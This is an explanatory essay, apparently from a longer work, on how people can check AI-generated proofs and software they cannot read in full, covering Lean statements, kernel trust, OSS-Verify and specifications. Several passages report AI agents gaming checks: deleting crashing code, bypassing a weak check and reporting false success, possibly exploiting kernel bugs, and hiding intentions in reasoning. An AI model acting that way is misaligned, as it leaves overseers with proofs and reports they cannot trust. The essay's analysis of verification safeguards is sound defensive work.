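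Unwritten reasoning is a bigger problem for records, and a translator cannot fix it. A translation is a new text written to convince a verifier, so the bank could not use it to find out what the agent had noticed. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the original reasoning to be readable could encourage a model to hide its intentions. A separate translator at least lets developers leave that reasoning alone. The bank could then ask for both texts, check the software against the translation, and search the original reasoning for signs of concealment, though an empty or unintelligible record would not rule concealment out.

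## What must people still read when a computer has checked the proof?

People must still read the formal statement, which is the exact claim proved, as well as the definitions it uses and the axioms the proof assumes. They can leave the proof itself to the computer, however long it is. The reading can take minutes or weeks, depending mainly on whether experts had already agreed on how to write the claim in a formal language.

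### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, expands each proof into a complete record of the logical rules it applies and the earlier results it relies on. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of that record, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careless or dishonest.

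The kernel establishes only that the theorem follows from the author's assumptions. Lean has three standard axioms, and a short command lists any others that a theorem depends on. An agent could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and a reader who didn't check that list could miss this.

An author can also write an assumption into the theorem itself. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes such a case. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted the proof and suggested that he put it into Lean. When he did so with AI agents, he found that one step needed a claim that his sixty-page argument never proved. Lean accepted the theorem with that claim as a stated hypothesis, so the kernel certified only that no such square exists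 if the claim is true. A reader who overlooked the hypothesis would think Fukui had solved the problem.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A wrong definition is harder to notice than an extra assumption. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose an agent defines "perfect" in Lean but forgets to exclude the number itself from the sum. It can then easily prove that no odd number above 1 is perfect, because the sum includes both 1 and the number itself, and so is always larger than the number. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, and the theorem's name and wording match the conjecture that no odd number is perfect, but the theorem is not about perfect numbers.

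Testing the definition on a known perfect number would expose the mistake. Under the faulty definition, 6 is not perfect, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His two lines of Lean look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. An agent told to prove or disprove the theorem could therefore produce a valid disproof of the Lean statement.

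Experts nearly made this kind of mistake when stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals 0. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so zeta has one there by default. According to Fukui, an early formulation of the hypothesis depended on this value, which nobody had chosen. If the value had been 0, the hypothesis as written would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1.

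### How much is there to read?

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but other statements rest on long chains of definitions. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's shared library, Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed for its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Reading the lines at ten seconds each would take two working days, and checking them would take much longer. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

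He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would probably be false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is not evidence against that kind of error.

A reader can sometimes avoid difficult definitions by using an equivalent claim. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland connected the Riemann proof to inequalities that are equivalent to the hypothesis but don't involve zeta. In one of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, the sum of all the divisors of any whole number *n* above 1 is less than *H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H*, where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Anyone with a calculator can understand this claim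 without knowing how it relates to prime numbers.

The mere presence of Lean code guarantees very little. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of those, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

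The claim can also change while AI agents are working on it, which *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls statement drift. To keep the statements fixed, the agents in that project worked from a shared plan under human supervision. They wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. The work also corrected mistakes in some of the published proof's conditions and error bounds that human readers had missed.

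### Can people trust the kernel?

A mistake in the kernel could let a false proof through, and AI systems have become good at finding such mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, links to reports on two rounds of kernel bugs from August 2026 and announces four additional kernels. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind it is consistent and the software that runs it works correctly. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but a false theorem would now have to get past several separately written programs.

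Breitner, who supervised the work, mentions in *Riemann con leche* (2026) a worry that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He had not yet seen an agent do this without being told to.

The axioms are less of a concern. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that, within a broad class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean proves exactly what standard set theory proves when we add the assumption that infinitely many very large infinite sets exist. Lagarias's inequality is in this class.

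A more practical difficulty is that running the check can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could not confirm that the code compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a finite set of cases, too large for a person to check, and had a computer check them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody could survey this one, so belief in the theorem, like belief in an experimental result, rested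 partly on evidence that the machine worked. Tymoczko compared relying on the computer to a community of mathematicians accepting whatever a genius called Simon tells them.

Paul Teller argued in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer only extends what people can check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that trusting a calculation always depends on evidence about whoever performed it.

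These replies seem right about the logic, but Tymoczko's worry about authority remains. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. It is a better kind of authority than Simon's, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check with a program written by someone else.

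Human readers do not always check a proof better than a computer does. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual stack of oranges. The proof had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work the journal's referees were reportedly "99% certain" of it, but they could not check all the calculations. Hales therefore organised a formal proof, which was finished in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 years of human work for 500,000 lines, while Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days.

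### Navier–Stokes: the meaning of a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The official problem lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one.

| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
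|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Repeating | Any smooth force | Some flow breaks down |

In September 2026 OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and spirals inward under a smooth force. Its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean. The written version is 166 pages long. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines.

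Outsiders did not have to read those lines to know that the proof was valid, but they did have to read how the statement defined a solution, a smooth force and finite energy. A small error in these definitions could have made the theorem trivial. Any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at time 1 solves the equations if the force is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into them. That force is smooth before time 1, so a formal statement that required smoothness only up to then would be easy to prove. The prize wording requires the force to stay smooth at time 1 and afterwards. OpenAI's proof meets this condition by making very large terms in the equations cancel almost exactly.

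Such slips do happen. In a January discussion, a Lean user argued that an earlier formal statement of the problem, from a largely AI-generated collection, was wrong (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Liu notes that people also disputed whether OpenAI's formal statement matches the informal one.

Even if the computer-checked statement matches the prize wording perfectly, people must still judge whether the problem as worded is the one mathematicians wanted solved. Proving statement C does not disprove A, because both would be true if a fluid left to itself always stayed smooth but a suitable external force could make it break down. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave out the force when they write the problem, because they assumed it made no difference. The article concludes that OpenAI solved the problem as written, but not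 as many experts imagine it.

Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the prize problem, so his view of what its wording means counts for a lot. He told Quanta Magazine (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*) that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI states that its result resolves the prize problem but does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took that decision as a sign of doubt, but given OpenAI's statement, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks of the proof.

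A principal who wants to know whether someone has proved one of the four statements therefore needs to check only the Lean certificate and its match with the official text. Finding out whether an undisturbed fluid can blow up requires a different theorem. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge posted a proof that such a fluid can blow up, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. They had not released the numerical part when Liu wrote, so other people could not yet replay the whole argument.

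### Yang–Mills: writing the test afterwards

OpenAI's October 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists required more from its readers, because deciding what to prove was part of the work. Proving only that some theory satisfies the usual general axioms for a quantum field theory would be too weak. That result is decades old, because a theory of particles that never interact satisfies those axioms. The theorem must also establish that the theory is Yang–Mills theory.

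In early November, Douglas and colleagues, a group of five physicists and mathematicians, reported that they were comparing the Lean definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with OpenAI's informal account. They had to write stronger tests than the one OpenAI offered. Checking the Riemann proof had taken only a day, largely because experts had written and checked its statement years before anyone had a proof.

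The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. A kernel cannot detect this, because a theorem's validity does not depend on who thought of it.

Some people objected that the committee kept the material private while checking it. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that 1,147 pages would stay unpublished even after the Lean version came out. On November 25 Douglas and colleagues released everything they still held, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. They still favour a short, fixed delay, so that readers get a proof with an account of what it does and does not establish. This would help readers who can't judge the formal statement, but they would have to rely on the committee for a few weeks before anyone else could check its work.

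### How AI proofs differ from human ones

Readers of an AI proof may find it unnecessarily long. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with the human-built Mathlib. One measure is compression, which is how much shorter a proof becomes when each repeated piece is proved once and then reused. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 lines with every repetition written out and 400 with none. An author who achieves 31 percent of the possible saving writes 814 lines, and one who achieves 73 percent writes 562.

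| Measure | OpenAI's proofs | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Possible compression realised | 31% | 73% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 55% | 86% |
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without | 40% | 13% |

An intermediate claim normally saves work or marks a stage in the argument, but in many of OpenAI's proofs these claims only add length. Most of the extra length overall comes from automation, Lean's built-in routines for filling in steps. Comparing these proofs with Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, may be somewhat unfair to AI, because Mathlib's contributors have spent years revising it for reuse, while OpenAI's projects only had to prove their theorems.

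Fukui reports that five days after the Riemann proof was released, a rewrite proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, down from more than 17 million. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, reading the rewrite would take less than six weeks instead of sixteen years. The reduction supports Alpöge's guess that most of the original was unnecessary, but the shorter version is still formal code that takes weeks to read and is far from an explanation.

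In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language, using only what came earlier in the book. They compared the results with the proofs in a standard English translation. They measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of sources that both cite by the number that either cites. For example, if a human proof cites A, B and C and an AI proof cites A, B, D and E, their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Proofs from repeated runs of one model had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with the human proofs. Proofs by different models also tended to resemble one another more than they resembled the human proofs.

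About 40 percent of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent in the human version. Li and colleagues describe this as building from the ground up instead of using later, more powerful results. Part of the difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves the basics unstated. In the three runs of one model, about 68 percent of the proofs followed the human route at a different level of detail, and 27 percent took a different route.

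Neither study tested how well people understand the proofs. Buckmaster's experience is more direct evidence, though from a single reader. He called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him, for a related problem about fluids, "the most horrendous I have ever read".

### Is correctness enough?

The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that the real product of mathematicians' work is human understanding. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter that called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight. Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao argue in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) that AI is the latest in a long line of human tools and that people should use it to expand human thought and understanding.

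In a guest post on Tao's blog, Hales says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

Hales is right about people who use theorems without extending them. For example, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers, implies that a well-known test for prime numbers never fails if it tries enough values, which for a 300-digit number means slightly under a million. A programmer who needs certainty can now make the supervisory decision to rely on this test without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

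Thurston's side is right about people who want to adapt a method, teach it or decide what to investigate next. These tasks are closer to executive decisions. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his own proof. Three days after the proof was certified, three other mathematicians proposed a collaborative project to produce a version that people can read. This work is further along for Navier–Stokes. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) removes several stages of OpenAI's construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections with a finite one.

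The Millennium Prize rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui thinks they belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the principles behind them concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Requiring that acceptance is reasonable for a prize meant to encourage human understanding, but it is no reason to doubt the theorems in the meantime.

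Fukui's practical argument for working to understand a checked proof is that methods spread only through people who understand them. OpenAI's account casts some doubt on this. After its agents had solved a simpler problem about fluids without friction, the company gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, which found their proof within days. If AI agents can regularly pass methods to one another like this, mathematicians will not need to understand one proof to get the next. They would still need to understand the subject well enough to choose the theorems and check the formal statements, and many would want to know why the results are true.

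## What can be established about software that nobody has read in full?

People can establish a lot about software without reading all of it, as long as they can say exactly what they want to know. A computer-checked proof can show that a program won't crash on any input up to a certain size, or that it never pays an invoice without two approvals. But if nobody has worked out what the owner wants the program to do, neither a proof nor a test can show that the program does it.

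### Why code is hard to judge

The engineers who receive two million lines of payments software can open any file and run the program as often as they like. But in general, neither reading nor running it will show them what it does on every input. For example, a ten-line program could try the odd numbers one by one and pay an invoice when it reaches a perfect number. Any programmer could follow each line, but nobody knows whether the program would ever pay, because nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. People can still settle the question for many particular programs, which is why verification is possible.

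A theorem also states what its proof is meant to show, but most software comes with no such statement. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python, one of the most popular programming languages, has no precise written definition. In practice, the language is defined by the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Their AI agents copied thousands of CPython's functions into Lean and proved theorems about them, which led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory, so they are clearly unintended. For less serious discrepancies, someone has to decide whether the program or the expectation is wrong.

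A logic bug is a fault that breaks such an unwritten rule. If the bank's software lets employees approve their own invoices, it will still run smoothly when they do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### Tests and automated tools

A passed test shows that the program gave the expected result on one input. Many tests together can support a statistical conclusion. If 3,000 payments drawn at random from a bank's normal business all go through correctly, the bank can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one such payment in 1,000 fails. At a million payments a day, that still allows hundreds of failures daily. The estimate also doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs that normal business never produces.

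Someone also has to know the right result for each test. If the agent that wrote the software also writes the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. An agent that wrongly believes the bank rounds foreign invoices up will write code that rounds up and a test that passes when it does.

Fuzzing avoids this problem by looking only for crashes, which are wrong whatever the program is for. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and records those that crash it. Another common method, static analysis, searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. *OpenAnt* (2026) notes that static analysis raises many false alarms and that fuzzing often covers only narrow classes of bugs. Neither method is likely to detect a flaw that lets employees approve their own invoices.

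### Human reviewers

Reading the code can reveal faults of any kind, but it is slow. An engineer reviewing 300 lines an hour would need more than three years of full-time work to read two million lines. Reviewers also miss faults. When Wen and colleagues had students judge short AI-written programs, the students accepted many incorrect ones. The bank's engineers might do better with more time and on code they know, but they would also have far more to read.

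Reviewing selected parts works best when the design of the software limits the harm that the other parts can do. Suppose every payment has to pass through one 500-line module that checks for two approvals. The engineers can read that module in an afternoon. If they also confirm that no other part can send money or forge an approval, they can establish that the rule holds even if the rest of the software is full of mistakes. This design resembles the clause that limits losses under a contract. The bank could ask the agent to build the software this way from the start.

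### Review by another model

A second AI model can read everything, and people can often quickly check what it finds. If it reports an input that makes the program pay twice, an engineer can try that input.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By late May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8 percent. That rate may not hold for the other 21,119, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings. It also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

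People still have to act on correct reports. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and some projects may have fixed bugs without telling Anthropic.

If a model finds no faults, the bank needs to know how many the model usually misses. The bank could plant 20 faults in a copy of the software, as it might when testing human reviewers. If the model found 16 of them, along with 40 real faults, about ten real faults would probably remain, or more if the real ones were harder to spot. A copy of the model that wrote the software is a poor choice of reviewer, because it may share the misunderstanding that caused a fault.

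### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic carried out the project, OSS-Verify, with the verification company Theorem.

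*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Verify works. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes a fuzzer's random inputs to the library. OSS-Verify compiles the harness and the library into a single program, adding checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then generates a theorem from this program and formal models of the processor and the Linux operating system. In essence, the theorem states that the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check, on every input smaller than 64 MB. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's small checking program accepts or rejects it.

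A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs below 64 MB, because their number has more than 150 million digits. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that covered 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger. Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines of proofs, because Rocq checks every line.

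But a person who wants to rely on a proof has to read the harness. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks. One function opens a block of data, another copies the next chunk, and a third closes the block. The nine-line harness opens a block, reads one chunk of at most 64 bytes and closes the block. OSS-Verify can prove that the harness never crashes on any input below the limit.

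The library nevertheless contains a serious bug. When a program asks for a chunk of data, the library should check how much is left, but it checks the total size instead. This doesn't affect the first chunk, so the theorem, which covers only programs that read once, is still true. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte block and then asks for 40 more, only 24 are left, and the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end, which could be confidential.

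Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For a compression library, the harness may compress a file, decompress it and check that the result matches the original. A proof then establishes that no file below the limit comes back damaged. It does not establish that the library makes files smaller, since a library that left every file unchanged would also pass.

Users also need to compare the theorem's assumptions with their own computers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists a fixed memory budget, programs that do one thing at a time, and a processor design called RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different system library. Leip's team has begun to verify programs under those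 more common conditions, but its first theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash while starting up.

Lim and colleagues propose a better harness, which can turn its input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. It would include the program that reads twice but exclude one that reads after closing the data, because a crash in that case would be the program's own fault. AI agents have written such harnesses for 29 libraries, and the researchers checked them by hand. Proving theorems about these harnesses is harder, and Lim and colleagues have published the theorems as open challenges. Anyone relying on these proofs would also have more to read, because each harness has to express all the rules for using its library.

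### When the agent changes the question

An agent told to prove that a program never crashes could delete the code that might crash. In OSS-Verify, when Claude finds a real bug in a library, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The system therefore penalises patches, gives credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for auditing. A user has to read those patches too, or they may rely on a proof about a different library from the one they run.

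*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports false successes by an agent that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries. The agent's designers added automatic checks that reject any change that weakens the claim being proved or adds assumptions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that bypassed a weak check and reported success.

The same paper describes honest failures, in which the proof was valid but the specification (the formal description of what the program should do) was inadequate. One encryption routine was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Another derived its keys with parts in the wrong order and still met every requirement in the specification.

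For this reason, people usually keep control of the specification. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), people approve every change that agents propose to the specifications of a widely used compression library. The proof for one function runs to 183,268 lines, but Rocq checks it, so they do not have to read it. A proof of memory safety would not have stopped an earlier attack on the software that contains this library, because the attackers tampered with the release process rather than exploiting a memory error. Users therefore still have to confirm that they are running the code that the proof covers.

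Human approval can also fail. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers may approve a wrong specification, which its system then prevents the agents from changing. Its designers also test specifications against the behaviour of existing software, but cannot prove them correct.

### From twenty person-years to a few weeks

Before AI agents could write proofs, the best-known verified program was seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Lim and colleagues report that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof.

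| Project | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 102 days |
| OSS-Verify | 239 harnesses for 123 libraries | 180 million lines | A few weeks |

Comparing seL4 with OSS-Verify makes the progress look greater than it was. The seL4 team proved that its kernel meets a detailed specification, while OSS-Verify mostly proves that a program does not crash when it uses a library in one particular way.

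The xv6 project is a fairer comparison. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a complete kernel that its developers had not designed for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof, helped design its specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6.

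Their main theorem is about what a user sees. If the user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the computer can print only that or one of several listed error messages. The theorem holds even if the power fails and the computer restarts. But a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, whose proof is 1.6 million lines long. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 once shows that it does respond. The theorem also does not rule out one program leaking data to another.

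Even when a theorem is ambitious, people may have to read far less than its proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved central security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need nine days for those 26,000 lines and more than six years for the proofs. Judging whether the specifications are right would take longer than reading them and would require expertise in cryptography.

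### Can a proof be trusted if nobody discusses it?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification could never give people much confidence in software. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which they explain the proof to colleagues, referees examine it, and other people simplify, generalise and use it. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for this. Nobody would read them, so people could believe them only "as a pure act of faith".

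"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes an imaginary programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The paper predicts that "the message will never read 'VERIFIED'", because real programs always contain mistakes and people would have to keep changing them.

That prediction was wrong. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of code, over three times as many as in their imaginary example, and Rocq accepts it. Their objection that a small change could mean starting again is also much weaker now, because an agent can write a new proof after each change.

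Their claim that unread proofs are worthless is also weak, because a proof checker is more reliable for long calculations than mathematicians checking each other's work. One of their own examples is a dispute between American and Japanese mathematicians who had proved contradictory results. The two groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. If both groups had started from the same definitions and written their proofs in a language such as Rocq, a computer would have rejected at least one of the proofs.

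The social process can instead concentrate on the parts that many proofs share, such as the proof checker and the model of the processor. These parts need scrutiny because they can contain mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, found a bug in the RISC-V model they relied on, even though it comes from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard. A mistake like that could undermine every proof that uses the model, but correcting it benefits every later proof.

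De Millo and colleagues were right that the step from what people want to a formal specification is itself informal, so no proof can cover it. They added that checking a program against a specification is worthwhile only if the two are independent. Independence matters more when one agent writes both, because it can build the same misunderstanding into each. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This makes sense for the code, but people would still have to review what the AI had proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that as proofs become easier to write, the difficulty moves to specifications and assumptions.

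Some specifications are also too long to be much help. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 rates of pay. A full specification would have to list them all, and checking it might be as much work as checking the program. But a person can read "no employee receives the same month's salary twice" in a few seconds, and a proof that the program follows this rule would cover all of its code. Verification saves a principal the most reading when a short rule applies to a large amount of code.

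Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that De Millo and colleagues had presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a wildly unrealistic idea of what verification could do. Engineers can use verification alongside other safeguards, and De Millo and colleagues gave a good reason to keep those safeguards. The designers of one programming language expected every program in it to be verified, so they made no special provision for handling errors while a program ran. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the Titanic, because a system fails worst when its designers are sure it cannot fail. Even with a proof that its software never pays an invoice twice, the bank should keep its daily payment limit and continue to reconcile its accounts.

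## Who can interpret a technical analysis for the principal?

An outside expert or a second AI system can interpret a technical analysis for the principal, but the principal then has to trust the interpreter. The interpretation helps only if the interpreter is competent and has no stake in the answer, and relying on it is safer if the principal can test the interpreter on cases with known answers. Risk reports, research proposals and financial disclosures often need an interpreter because, unlike a proof in Lean, they have no formal statement for a computer to check.

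### A trap that no analyst can find

Sometimes no interpreter is good enough. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2010) show how a seller can publish the contents of many financial products and still conceal from even the most sophisticated banks that some are riskier than they look.

Arora and colleagues give a simple example of a contract that only its seller can price. It contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out only if the last digit of one of that number's factors equals next January's unemployment rate, rounded to the nearest whole number. The seller made the number by multiplying two smaller ones and so knows its factors, but buyers have no practical way to find them.

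Nobody trades such contracts, but a similar trick works with bundles of loans. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of loans, such as loans to New Jersey borrowers with similar credit scores. In 20 of the classes every loan will default, and in the others each loan has an even chance of defaulting. Only the seller knows which classes are bad. The seller makes 1,000 products, each with one loan from each of 100 classes, and publishes what each product contains. A product pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default.

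| Bad loans in the product | Chance that it pays nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 11% |

If the seller assigns loans at random, each product gets about two bad ones, and about two of the 1,000 products pay nothing. If the seller instead puts 20 bad loans into each of 100 products and none into the rest, about twelve pay nothing. In that case, buyers who assumed random assignment have paid too much, and the seller can blame the losses on bad luck.

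In this small example, buyers would catch the seller because any two bad classes would appear together in 100 products, compared with about ten by chance. In a larger market, a careful seller can concentrate the bad loans less, so that no pair of classes stands out. Buyers then have to look for a whole group of classes that appears too often in some group of products. Even with 1,000 classes, there are about 3 × 10^41 possible groups of 20.

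Computer scientists call this the densest subgraph problem. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain sizes of market and trap, no polynomial-time method can reliably tell a rigged set of products from a random one. The assumption was consistent with the best algorithms known at the time, but nobody had proved it. Better algorithms would reduce the calculated losses.

Suppose the bad classes would cost buyers $1 million if they bought the loans directly. With 10,000 loans in each product and four classes for every product, the formulas give a loss of about $40,000 under random assignment and $2 million under rigging, ignoring constant factors. Rigged bundling therefore leaves buyers worse off than buying the loans directly, although bundling is supposed to protect them from a seller who knows more. Rigging does less damage with the more common kind of product, which pays less as defaults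 rise instead of paying nothing at all. It still increases the loss on these products, but never above the original $1 million.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could find the trap without knowing which classes were bad, by checking every possible group, so the published contents are enough in principle. Hiring an analyst doesn't help, because the analyst would need to do the same search, which is impossible in practice. An honest seller also has no known simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no trap.

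Buyers could instead ask the seller to name the bad classes, so that anyone could count the bad loans in each product. They could also ask for a public lottery to assign the loans, so that the seller could not rig the products and nobody would have to check for tampering. Arora and colleagues also propose products that resist tampering, at least in their simplest setting.

### Why known facts can be hard to use

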